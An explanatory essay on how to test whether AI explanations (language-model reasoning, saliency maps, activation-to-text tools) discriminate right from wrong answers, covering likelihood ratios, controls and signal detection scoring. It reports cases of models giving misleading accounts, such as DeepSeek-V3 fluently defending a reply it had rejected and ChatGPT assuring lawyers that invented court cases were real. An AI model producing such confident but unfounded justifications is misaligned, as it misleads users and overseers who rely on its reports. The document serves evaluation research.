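# Explanations that justify the wrong answer equally well, and how to test for them

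## What is wrong with an explanation that would fit any answer

Many AI systems come with explanations of their answers. The explanation may be a paragraph of reasoning that a language model writes, a picture that marks the parts of an X-ray a network relied on, or a description in words of what happened inside the network. Doctors, programmers and safety researchers read such explanations to decide whether to believe an answer or trust the system behind it. Both uses assume that the explanation would have looked worse if the answer had been wrong or the system had worked differently, but people often don't check this. An explanation is non-discriminating if it would be about as convincing in support of a different answer. Such an explanation gives the reader no reason to prefer the answer it came with.

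In an example from Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V3 had to choose the better of two replies to the same user. It chose Response B, saying that B tried to steer the discussion back to practical steps, while Response A was "unhelpful and repetitive". The experimenter then falsely told the model that it had preferred A and asked what made A stronger. The model wrote that A dealt directly with the user's request and stayed focused, whereas B brought in a confusing tangent. Both explanations are fluent and point to features of the replies, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

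The exchange is not typical. In the pilot it comes from, the model caught 99 of 100 such false attributions, and since the question was which reply is better, neither choice was plainly wrong. People did worse. When Wu secretly swapped the replies that human annotators had chosen, the annotators missed 91% of the swaps, and one called a reply they had just passed over "specific and accurate". But a model will defend a rival answer without being tricked if it is simply asked to. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave a model an image, a question and a candidate answer, and told it to explain why this was the answer, as if it had reached that answer itself. The instruction was the same for right and wrong candidates. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a finished explanation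 for one option, with instructions to rewrite it in support of another, in the same style and structure.

### How much a convincing explanation is worth

Suppose a judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer, thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. The judge then reads an explanation and finds it convincing. How much should the judge's estimate change?

That depends on two numbers: how often the judge finds explanations convincing when the answer is correct, and how often when it is wrong. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

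odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the chance that the answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Then 54 correct answers and 34 wrong ones have convincing explanations. About 61% of these 88 answers are correct, roughly one percentage point more than the 60% of all answers. If the judge instead found the explanation convincing for 30% of the wrong answers and still 90% of the correct ones, 12 wrong answers would have convincing explanations, and 54 of 66, or about 82%, would be correct.

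| Convincing when correct | Convincing when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance correct after a convincing explanation | Chance correct after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 61% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 99% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 90% | 53% |

The tools in the first two rows share the same 90%, so rating tools by how often people like their explanations of correct answers would score the two identically, although one is nearly worthless and the other is useful. The third tool's explanations almost always convince the judge, but they don't help the judge tell whether an answer is right. The fourth tool's explanations usually fail to convince, but when one does, the judge has good reason to believe the answer.

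Two things follow for anyone choosing a tool. First, the ratio does not belong to the text alone. It belongs to the tool together with the judge and the kind of question, and a radiologist may get a ratio of 3 from explanations that give a layperson 1.06. Second, no amount of careful reading of one explanation will reveal the number in the second column. For that one needs explanations of wrong answers. This is why the DeepSeek exchange is worrying. A model that can write an equally good case for a rival answer will probably write an equally good case when it gives the rival answer by mistake. (Only probably: a defence of an assigned answer may read differently from a defence of an honest error, and the difference has to be measured.)

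*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) retells how New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in reputable legal databases. Presumably it would have written much the same about genuine cases. If so, the reply had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost no evidence that the cases existed.

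### From Popper to interpretability research

The complaint is much older than language models. In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 that did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained it with the theory, though he had never seen the child. Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. In Freud's terms, the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. In Adler's terms, both feel inferior; the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. He considered this a weakness, though the theories' admirers considered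 it a strength. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, so finding them in their usual positions would have refuted it.

From this Popper drew his criterion of falsifiability: a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. The likelihood ratio is a gentler standard, and for AI explanations a better one. Few explanation tools rule anything out absolutely, and a tool that convinces judges of 30% of wrong answers is far from useless. Even Popper did not apply his criterion mechanically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation never suffices to overturn a theory, because the observation may itself be mistaken. (He also denied that science uses induction at all, so he might not have welcomed the arithmetic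 above.)

His example applies here with one adjustment. A single explanation can be specific and checkable, such as the statement that Response B contains a tangent, even if the procedure that produced it rules out no answer. Adler's diagnosis of one child might have been right, but the problem was that he would have had a diagnosis for any child.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, applied the point to the person doing the explaining: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." His essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist* tells of a stranger in a chatroom who said that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance and been told by the paramedics that it was nothing. Yudkowsky knew that ambulance crews take such patients to hospital, but he reasoned that if the paramedics had left, the pains must have been harmless. The friend had made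 the story up. Yudkowsky's explanation had felt a little forced to him, and he regretted ignoring the feeling. A person who explains something false at least has a chance of noticing that it feels forced, but someone who reads a language model's polished explanation may get no such warning, because the prose won't necessarily be clumsier when the answer is wrong.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) applies Popper's argument to research on how neural networks work. One of its two main examples is the saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. Suppose the map for a picture of a cat highlights the ears. That looks right because people think of ears as typical of cats. But many saliency methods emphasise edges whatever the network has learned, and people notice edges anyway, so the map would probably have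 looked right regardless of what the network had learned. Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to say beforehand which result would count against a claim, to compare each method with a baseline, and to be most suspicious of the visualisations that feel most intuitive.

They also show how to make a claim testable. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to be wrong. We can check whether such neurons exist, but that does little to establish whether the network needs them. A stronger claim is that disabling neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and lower it further the more selectively those neurons respond. This version also specifies what we should see if the network instead spreads the feature over many neurons. An explanation of a single answer can likewise be proved wrong if it has consequences that somebody can check.

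### Two questions that a test can ask

The lawyers wanted to know whether the cases existed, and did not care how ChatGPT worked. The reader of the saliency map wants to know what the network did with the image, and may want to know this even when the answer is obviously right, because a network that recognises cats by the sofa they sit on will fail outdoors. Whether an explanation depends on what the model did is therefore a separate question from whether it helps a judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio applies to both questions, but for the lawyers the claim being tested is that the answer is correct, while for the reader of the map it is that the network used the ears.

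The usual vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its readers, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a court that sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the court would base a legal decision on reasons the model never used.

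A faithful explanation reflects what the model did, but plausibility alone doesn't show whether an answer is correct. A tool's explanations can be plausible every time, like those of the 99% tool in the table. Plausibility helps a judge only when it is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg devised a tool that helps users judge a model's answers without showing how the model reached them. The tool draws a heatmap over the text, highlighting random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the maps that highlight content words and distrust the others. Yet every map is false as a description of the model, which paid no special attention to the highlighted parts. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme, but any correlation between nice-looking explanations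 and correct answers will produce some of the same benefit. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

An explanation can also be faithful and still fail to expose a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets the year of a treaty wrong, calculates correctly from that year, and reports each step exactly as it took it. The report is faithful, but a reader who does not know the year will find it as convincing as a report with the right one, and will accept the wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a stranger case. In some systems, one component highlights part of the text and a second decides from that part alone. Researchers usually accept such highlights as faithful, since the second component receives nothing else. But the first component could settle the answer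 by itself and signal it through position, with a highlight near the beginning for "positive" and one near the end for "negative". The decision would still depend on the highlight, but a reader would learn nothing about the reason for it from the highlighted words.

The two questions therefore need separate experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and will always differ from it on some inputs. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem,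 because researchers rely on indirect measures with different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

People are most tempted to merge the two questions when a language model explains itself. Sarkar argues that such explanations cannot be faithful at all, because the model runs again to write them and produces another output without access to a record of how the first came about. He still thinks they can be useful, because they may prompt a user to examine the answer. He would therefore answer "no" to the question about the model and possibly "yes" to the question about the judge.

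His first claim seems too strong. The same network processes the same question both times, so it could give an accurate account without any stored record. Experiments can test whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at naming the edits that would change their own decisions, although one style of prompt made the explanations look more human while making them less faithful. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Archit Rastogi (2026) tests a stated reason by changing the profile the model was given. If a model says that it rejected a film because the profile does not mention the director's death, he adds a sentence that mentions it and asks again. The evidence over the whole study was mixed, but in one such case the model switched to the film it had rejected, whereas an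 irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice.

### The kinds of explanation in use

Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output, and saliency maps are the best-known form. Activation-to-text tools, such as natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, describe in words an activation, which is the vector of numbers inside a network at one layer and position while it processes an input. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and the answer may or may not depend on it. Developers also show explanations to human or AI judges who must accept or reject an answer. The danger is that explanations can make a judge more willing to accept any answer (a shift in the criterion) without making the judge better at telling right from wrong (discriminability). In consultancy, one model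 argues for one answer before a judge, and in debate a second model argues against the first, in the hope that a wrong answer is harder to defend under attack. Some explanations let a reader predict what the model would do if the input changed, a property that researchers call counterfactual simulatability. These come closest to what Popper asked for, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

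## How to set up a test: wrong answers, controls and scores

Researchers often publish an explanation tool without collecting explanations of wrong answers. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. About a third of the papers offered no evidence beyond examples that looked reasonable. Some researchers checked whether a method gives different explanations for different outputs, but the reviewers found this check only for heatmaps.

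Suppose a hospital wants to test a tool that explains how a model reads chest X-rays. The hospital must choose which wrong answers to use, how to get explanations for them, what to compare those explanations with and how to score the result. The best choices depend on whether it wants to learn what the model did with the image or to find out if the explanations help its doctors catch mistakes.

### Choosing the wrong answer

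If an X-ray shows pneumonia, one wrong answer to try is the model's second choice, perhaps fluid in the lungs. This is a hard test because the second choice usually has a lot of evidence for it and is the mistake the model is most likely to make on a similar image.

A runner-up answer may not be clearly wrong. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 commonsense questions and picked a "second-best answer" for each, which they considered only slightly worse than the official one. One question is what the government sometimes has too much of, and "trouble" counts as a wrong answer, though an explanation that persuades a reader to choose it is hardly misleading.

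A random alternative, such as a broken collarbone, is plainly wrong and easy to pick. A tool that finds convincing signs of a broken collarbone in a picture of pneumonia has failed badly, but finding none is only an easy test to pass, since the tool may still justify "pneumonia" and "fluid" equally well. Nauta and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which researchers requested explanations for the model's least likely output. These explanations should be empty, so the researchers counted how many were not.

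A tester should also keep wrong answers that nobody can defend. In a second task, Ajwani and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found it almost impossible for people or models to argue that a sentence which follows from another contradicts it, so they left such cases out. But explanations expose these errors best, so a test without them makes explanations look worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than they are over the full range of errors.

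Natural errors are the wrong answers that the model gives by itself. Doctors will meet these errors in practice, so they are the best choice for testing whether explanations help doctors. But a good model makes few of them, and mostly on hard cases. If explanations of wrong answers look worse, that may be because the cases were harder to explain.

A tester who has too few natural errors can add invented ones by taking questions that the model answers correctly and having a model write a plausible wrong answer to each. These invented errors may be too easy to spot, however. In a study by Cai and colleagues, AI judges that had not yet seen any explanation rejected 84% of the invented errors and only 42% of the natural ones, though the questions with invented errors were also easier. A hospital that needs both kinds to have enough errors should report them separately.

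### Getting an explanation for it

Some tools let the user choose the target, which is the output to be explained. For example, a heatmap method can score each part of the X-ray for its contribution to either "pneumonia" or "fluid". The image and the model stay the same, so any difference between the two maps comes from the change of target. The size of that difference is the tool's target sensitivity. This is the cleanest comparison available, but many tools don't allow it. A tool that describes an activation in words, for instance, may not let the user choose a target.

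The tester can instead make the model give the wrong answer. One way is an adversarial attack, a slight change to the input that flips the model's output. The explanation should then change too. Another way is to give a misleading hint. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies tools that turn activations into text. Denamganaï put hints before multiple-choice questions, for instance that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. The hints made Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, choose the named option 15 to 35 percentage points more often.

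With a hint, the tester knows what caused the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. But the hint changes the input as well as the answer, so the explanation may differ only because it describes a different input. Denamganaï therefore added prompts in which the same hint named the option that the model chose without the hint.

The easiest method is to give a language model a wrong answer and tell it to argue for it. This works for any question and needs no access to the inside of the model. But a forceful instruction may produce an explanation unlike the one a model gives when it makes a mistake on its own. Ajwani and colleagues told their models to convince an audience that the wrong option was "definitely correct" and not to acknowledge that other options were possible. People who want an answer explained rarely give such instructions. Cai and colleagues used a plainer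 instruction, to explain why this is the answer, which is closer to ordinary use. Whatever the wording, the explanations of correct answers must come from the same instruction. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a difference between the explanations comes from the wrong answer or from the instruction.

### Controls, and the rival account that each one tests

An explanation can score well without giving the real reason for a choice. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, asks anyone who credits a language model with explaining people's choices to name the weaker systems that could have earned the same result. One of these is a narrator that is given the person's choice and then writes a reason for it. If the narrator's reasons are as plausible and as useful for prediction as the model's, then neither quality is evidence that the model found the real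 reason.

In a test of any explanation tool, a control condition is a version of the test in which the explanation is absent, empty, mismatched or taken from a system with nothing to explain. Each control tests a specific alternative reason for a good result.

| Control | What the tester does | Rival account it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Shows the judge only the question and the answer | The judge would have decided the same way anyway |
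| Generic text | Adds text that sounds like an explanation but says nothing about the case | Any text in the style of an explanation has this effect |
| Another item's explanation | Adds a real explanation of a different case | Specific detail in the right style is enough, whether or not it fits the case |
| Randomised weights | Runs the tool on a network with random weights | The tool gives such explanations for any network |
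| Shuffled evidence | Keeps the candidate accounts but swaps in another case's evidence | The true account gives itself away by its wording |
| Transcript alone | Lets a reader see the text that the model received, but nothing from inside the model | The tool's output could have come from the text without the model's internals |

Generic text matters because judges may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two AI judges were right in 45.0% of cases without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. Someone who left out the placebo might credit the real explanations with a gain of three points, although a placebo produced almost one of the three. (None of the differences was statistically significant.)

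An explanation from another item isn't a fully neutral comparison. One example from Cai and colleagues discusses Tajikistan's share of disease burden, and a judge who reads it under an unrelated question will probably become suspicious. Their judges did become much stricter. The control shows that judges attend to the content, but its baseline is artificially low, so it would be unfair to measure the benefit of real explanations against it.

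*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using randomised weights and related controls. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The tester can randomise the whole network, randomise only one block, or use a partly trained version, and each control tests something slightly different about where the explanation comes from. A tool that gives the same explanation for a trained and a random network cannot be describing what the trained network learned. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change with the network and still be false.

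When a test asks readers to pick the true account out of several, shuffled evidence is a way to check whether they need the evidence to choose correctly. Denamganaï made false accounts by changing one or two claims in a true one. Those changes might leave the false accounts with some shared oddity of wording, which would let a reader find the true one without using the evidence. To measure this, he gave each reader the evidence from a different conversation and scored the reader again. Guessing would score 0.5, but these scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. One reader scored 0.70 with the wrong evidence, so its score of 0.72 with the right evidence doesn't show that it used the evidence.

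The transcript control is the most important one for tools meant to reveal what a model represents internally. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the input text. It matched or beat the activation-to-text tools they tested on benchmarks from earlier work, so good scores on those benchmarks were no evidence that the tools had extracted anything beyond the text.

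### Scoring the result

The simplest score is how similar the explanations of two targets are. For heatmaps, the tester can add up the differences pixel by pixel or use a standard index of structural similarity, and a large difference counts in the tool's favour. This needs no judge, so the test can run on thousands of images. But a tool with some randomness will also give different maps for the same target, so the tester has to measure that difference first. For written explanations, similarity is close to useless, because two explanations can have little in common and still both be convincing, as DeepSeek's defences of Response A and Response B were.

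Nauta and colleagues also describe a score that works for text. The tester trains a separate classifier to guess the target from the explanation. If the classifier fails, the explanation contains little that is specific to the answer. It may succeed only because the text includes a phrase like "so the answer is fluid", so the tester should delete such phrases first. Even then, a high score only shows that the explanation depends on the target, because a convincing case for the wrong answer is also easy to recognise as a case for that answer.

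Picking the true account from a set of rivals comes closer to what an overseer has to do. Denamganaï scores a reader by the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one. He then subtracts the score with shuffled evidence, which he calls the floor, and divides by the room for improvement:

gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The reader with a score of 0.72 and a floor of 0.70 gains about 7%, where 0% means the evidence did not help and 100% means it led to a perfect ranking. This score's weakness is that someone has to know which account is true, which is easy for claims about a conversation but hard for claims about what a model was planning.

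If the question is whether explanations help a judge, the natural score is the judge's decisions. Two rates describe them. The hit rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, turns these rates into two other numbers:

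d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The method assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts the answer if the impression is strong enough. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point above which the judge accepts an answer, measured from halfway between the averages. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

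### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

In an invented example, the hospital's doctors judge 800 of the model's answers, 500 correct and 300 wrong, once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 400 of 500 (80%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 150 of 300 (50%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Right decisions in total | 550 of 800 (69%) | 550 of 800 (69%) |
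| d′ | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.96 |

The doctors now accept 60 more wrong answers than before and 60 more correct ones, so accuracy is unchanged. But an accepted answer is less trustworthy, since 69% of accepted answers are now correct, down from 73%.

The criterion fell from −0.42 to −0.96, while d′ barely changed. The explanations made the doctors more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, but hardly any better at telling them apart. The hospital could have got nearly the same result without explanations by telling its doctors to be less strict. That might be sensible if wrongly rejecting a correct answer did more harm than accepting a wrong one, but then the hospital should make that choice deliberately.

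Accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are correct. With the same acceptance rates and equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, accuracy would fall from 65% to 61%. If 80% of the answers were correct, it would rise from 74% to 80%, and the hospital might report that explanations had improved its doctors' decisions. Something similar happens in real experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on an AI more, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase was on wrong predictions. People's overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

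Other single scores, such as the flip rate, also have faults. The flip rate is the share of a judge's correct rejections that turn into acceptances once an explanation is added. Cai and colleagues point out that a judge who rejected 80 wrong answers and flips on 40 gets the same flip rate as one who rejected 4 and flips on 2. Reporting both acceptance rates, along with d′ and c, is safer.

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of correct and of wrong answers are equally spread out. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) states this assumption in its analysis of how people respond to AI recommendations. If the spreads differ, d′ can change even when only the criterion has moved, so a change from 0.84 to 0.88 should carry little weight. If judges rate their confidence instead of only answering yes or no, the tester can compare them at several levels of strictness and check the assumption.

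The other problem is that z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items before dividing. It does the same for false alarms. With this correction, a judge who accepts all 20 correct answers gets a hit rate of 97.6% and a z of 1.98. If there were 100 correct answers and the judge accepted them all, z would be 2.58. Judges with perfect records therefore look better the more items they see, so conditions should have equal numbers of items.

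### Design mistakes that decide the result in advance

The most common overstatement is to claim that explanations work "equally well" for right and wrong answers after testing only wrong ones. In the study by Ajwani and colleagues, people rated how convincing a wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, Claude's from 3.66 to 3.72 and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. So explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, but the same people did not rate explanations of correct answers. If those had raised ratings by two points, the explanations would have been fairly good evidence that an answer was right, even though they also raised ratings of wrong ones.

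The same figures show why ratings should be compared within each group. The ratings before any explanation should not depend on which model would later supply it, yet they range from 2.96 to 3.74. That gap is larger than the effect of any of the explanations, so comparing one group's ratings before an explanation with another group's ratings after one would have measured mostly the difference between the groups. Ajwani and colleagues avoided this by comparing ratings within each group.

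Two answers may also rest on the same evidence. Pneumonia and fluid can both appear as a cloudy patch, and a model may use the same patch to weigh both. A heatmap that marks the patch for either answer would then be faithful, although its target sensitivity is low and it would not help the doctors choose between the two. This is a reason to include some targets whose evidence lies elsewhere, such as at the collarbone. A stricter remedy is to build cases in which the tester knows what the model uses. One team in the review by Nauta and colleagues made artificial pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in the colour of a certain part, so an accurate map had to mark that part.

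Sometimes the judge already knows the answer. A doctor who can see at a glance that an X-ray shows pneumonia will accept "pneumonia" whatever explanation comes with it, so a test full of such cases will show that explanations have no effect. *Beyond AI advice* deals with this by counting only the cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation. Its hit rate is the share of these cases in which the person then accepts correct advice, and its false-alarm rate is the share in which the person accepts wrong advice.

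Knowledge of the answers can also make a useless tool look good. In the hint experiment, Denamganaï tested whether a reader could tell when a hint had changed the model's answer. By design, the hints that changed the answer pointed to wrong options, while the others pointed to the model's own choice, which was usually right. A reader who knew the subject could therefore say that the hint had changed the answer whenever it pointed to a wrong option. On one set of questions, this trick scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, without any information about the model. Shuffling the evidence did not expose the trick, because it also removed the question, which the reader needed to judge whether the option was wrong. Denamganaï had to separately score the cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option, where the trick scores exactly 0.5.

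AI judges also need to see each pair of accounts in both orders. Denamganaï used a model to filter his test items, and when it compared two true accounts of the same thing, it picked the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. It tended to choose whichever came first. He therefore kept a false account only if the model rejected it in both positions.

### How many items are enough

If a judge accepts 50 of 100 wrong answers, the judge's true rate could easily be 40% or 60%. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. The margin is smaller for rates near 0% or 100%, and is about 6 points at 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. If a tool convinces judges of 90% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones, a tester needs nearly 700 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

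The margins of error on d′ are wider than people expect. Suppose the hospital had found the same acceptance rates with only 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in each condition, and had used different answers in the two conditions. c would have fallen by 0.54, with a margin of about 0.3, so the doctors would clearly have become readier to accept answers. d′ would have risen by 0.04, with a margin of about 0.6. The data would therefore be consistent with a true d′ of 1.4 with explanations, which would let the doctors accept 80% of correct answers and only 29% of wrong ones. A small test can thus show that explanations shift the criterion without showing whether they also help doctors tell correct answers from wrong ones. Using the same answers in both conditions usually narrows the margins.

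For the same reason, a tester can't rank two tools just because one result is statistically significant and the other is not. When Denamganaï reworded the true accounts in a test with 96 conversations, one kind of reader's gain from the explanations was significantly above zero, while the gains of several others were not. But when he compared the readers directly, the differences between them were not significant.

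Finally, the sample size that matters is the number of separate cases, because ten explanations or judgments of one X-ray all share whatever is peculiar to that X-ray. The placebo experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* contains 600 judgments, but they fall into only 60 groups, each about a single item. Its failure to find a benefit from explanations is therefore weaker evidence than 600 independent judgments would provide.

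## Testing heatmaps and other feature attributions

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps of a network's evidence, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where the example appears, Rudin argued that such maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them.

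We can't tell from one photograph how common the problem is, or whether it comes from the method, the network or the way people colour the maps. Later experiments suggest that all three contribute.

### How to draw a map for an answer the network rejected

An image classifier gives each possible class a score, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest score. An attribution method estimates how much each part of the image contributed to one of these scores. The user chooses which score, so the method can produce a heatmap for "flute" even if the network gave that class a very low score.

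A gradient map shows how much the score for the chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly. To compute it, the software puts a 1 on that class and a 0 on all the others, then sends this signal backward through the network, multiplying it by each layer's weights. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The signal gets through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive for this image. The maps are usually noisy.

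Guided backpropagation works like ordinary backpropagation, except that each ReLU also discards any negative signal passed back to it. This makes the maps much cleaner, often with crisp outlines of the object.

Grad-CAM traces a class score back to a layer near the top of a convolutional network, rather than to the pixels. By that layer, the image has become a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, these grids are 7 by 7. Grad-CAM uses the gradient to weight each channel by how much it matters to the chosen class, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to fit the image. The maps for "husky" and "flute" therefore combine the same grids with different weights.

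### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier takes two features as input, with values 3 and 1. Class A's score is twice the first feature plus the second, and class B's is twice the first minus the second. For a linear model like this, the natural attribution for each feature is its weight multiplied by its value.

| Target | Weights | Score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (2, 1) | 7 | (6, 1) |
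| Class B | (2, −1) | 5 | (6, −1) |
| A's score minus B's | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) |

The classifier answers A. The maps for A and B both assign nearly all the attribution to the first feature and differ only in the sign of the second feature's attribution. Many heatmaps don't show signs. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) say that the usual practice for gradient maps is to sum absolute values over the colour channels. With absolute values, both attributions become (6, 1) and the maps are identical.

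Both maps are accurate, since the first feature did contribute 6 points to each score. But that did not affect which class won, because it raised both scores equally. Attributing the difference between the scores shows that A's 2-point lead came entirely from the second feature, which looked unimportant in both maps.

Rescaling can hide even more. A class C with weights (1, ½) would have a score of 3.5 and an attribution of (3, ½), which is half of A's for each feature. If the software stretches each map to fill the whole colour range, as it usually does, A and C get the same picture. This might partly explain the flute result, because a very weak signal looks as bright as a strong one after rescaling. Anyone who compares two maps should keep the signs and use one colour scale for both.

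### Why maps from real networks look alike

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave the classifier VGG-16 a picture of a tabby cat and drew maps for the model's top class and for several random classes. The gradient maps changed greatly with the class, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

To find out why, they analysed a small network with random weights: one layer of filters, a layer of ReLUs and a layer that computes the scores. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image for every class, even though the network has learned nothing and a heatmap explaining its scores ought to look like noise.

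The filters that are active on a small patch of the image all resemble the patch a little. Guided backpropagation keeps only the active filters that have a positive weight for the chosen class, and adding up many of these gives back the patch. A different class selects different filters, but their sum is about the same. An ordinary gradient map also keeps the negative weights, so the filters cancel out and leave noise. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to recover the image with an error below 0.1. The proof assumes random weights, so it does not apply directly to trained networks, but the maps of the tabby came from a trained one.

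Sixt and colleagues found a related fault in methods that send a quantity called relevance, rather than the gradient, down the network. Several of these methods allow only positive relevance. In a simple example, the relevance for two classes starts on two different units, and each layer passes two thirds of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and one third to that unit's neighbour. After one layer, the split is 67 to 33 for one class and 33 to 67 for the other. After three layers, it is 52 to 48 and 48 to 52, so the two maps are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any long chain of such non-negative steps makes the maps converge like this. The starting relevance can then change only the map's overall brightness, which rescaling removes.

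Sixt and colleagues checked eight methods on trained networks. Only DeepLIFT kept the information from the later layers, which decide between classes. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when they removed that step, it failed too. This is good evidence that the other methods fail because they lack that step. With one of the failing methods, the maps of the same image for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Other researchers had used that method to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

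*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these methods by interpreting their maps as showing the information a network used, rather than how important each pixel was. Two classes could then have the same map without either map being wrong. Even if this is right, a doctor can't use such a map to decide between two diagnoses.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, dispute Nie and colleagues' claim that guided backpropagation maps contain no information about the class. They took photographs with objects of several classes and compared the maps for each pair of classes. Almost the same pixels were non-zero in both maps, as Nie and colleagues would expect. But the maps' average values differed, in some pairs by as much as 80% of the larger average, and the usual rescaling hides this difference.

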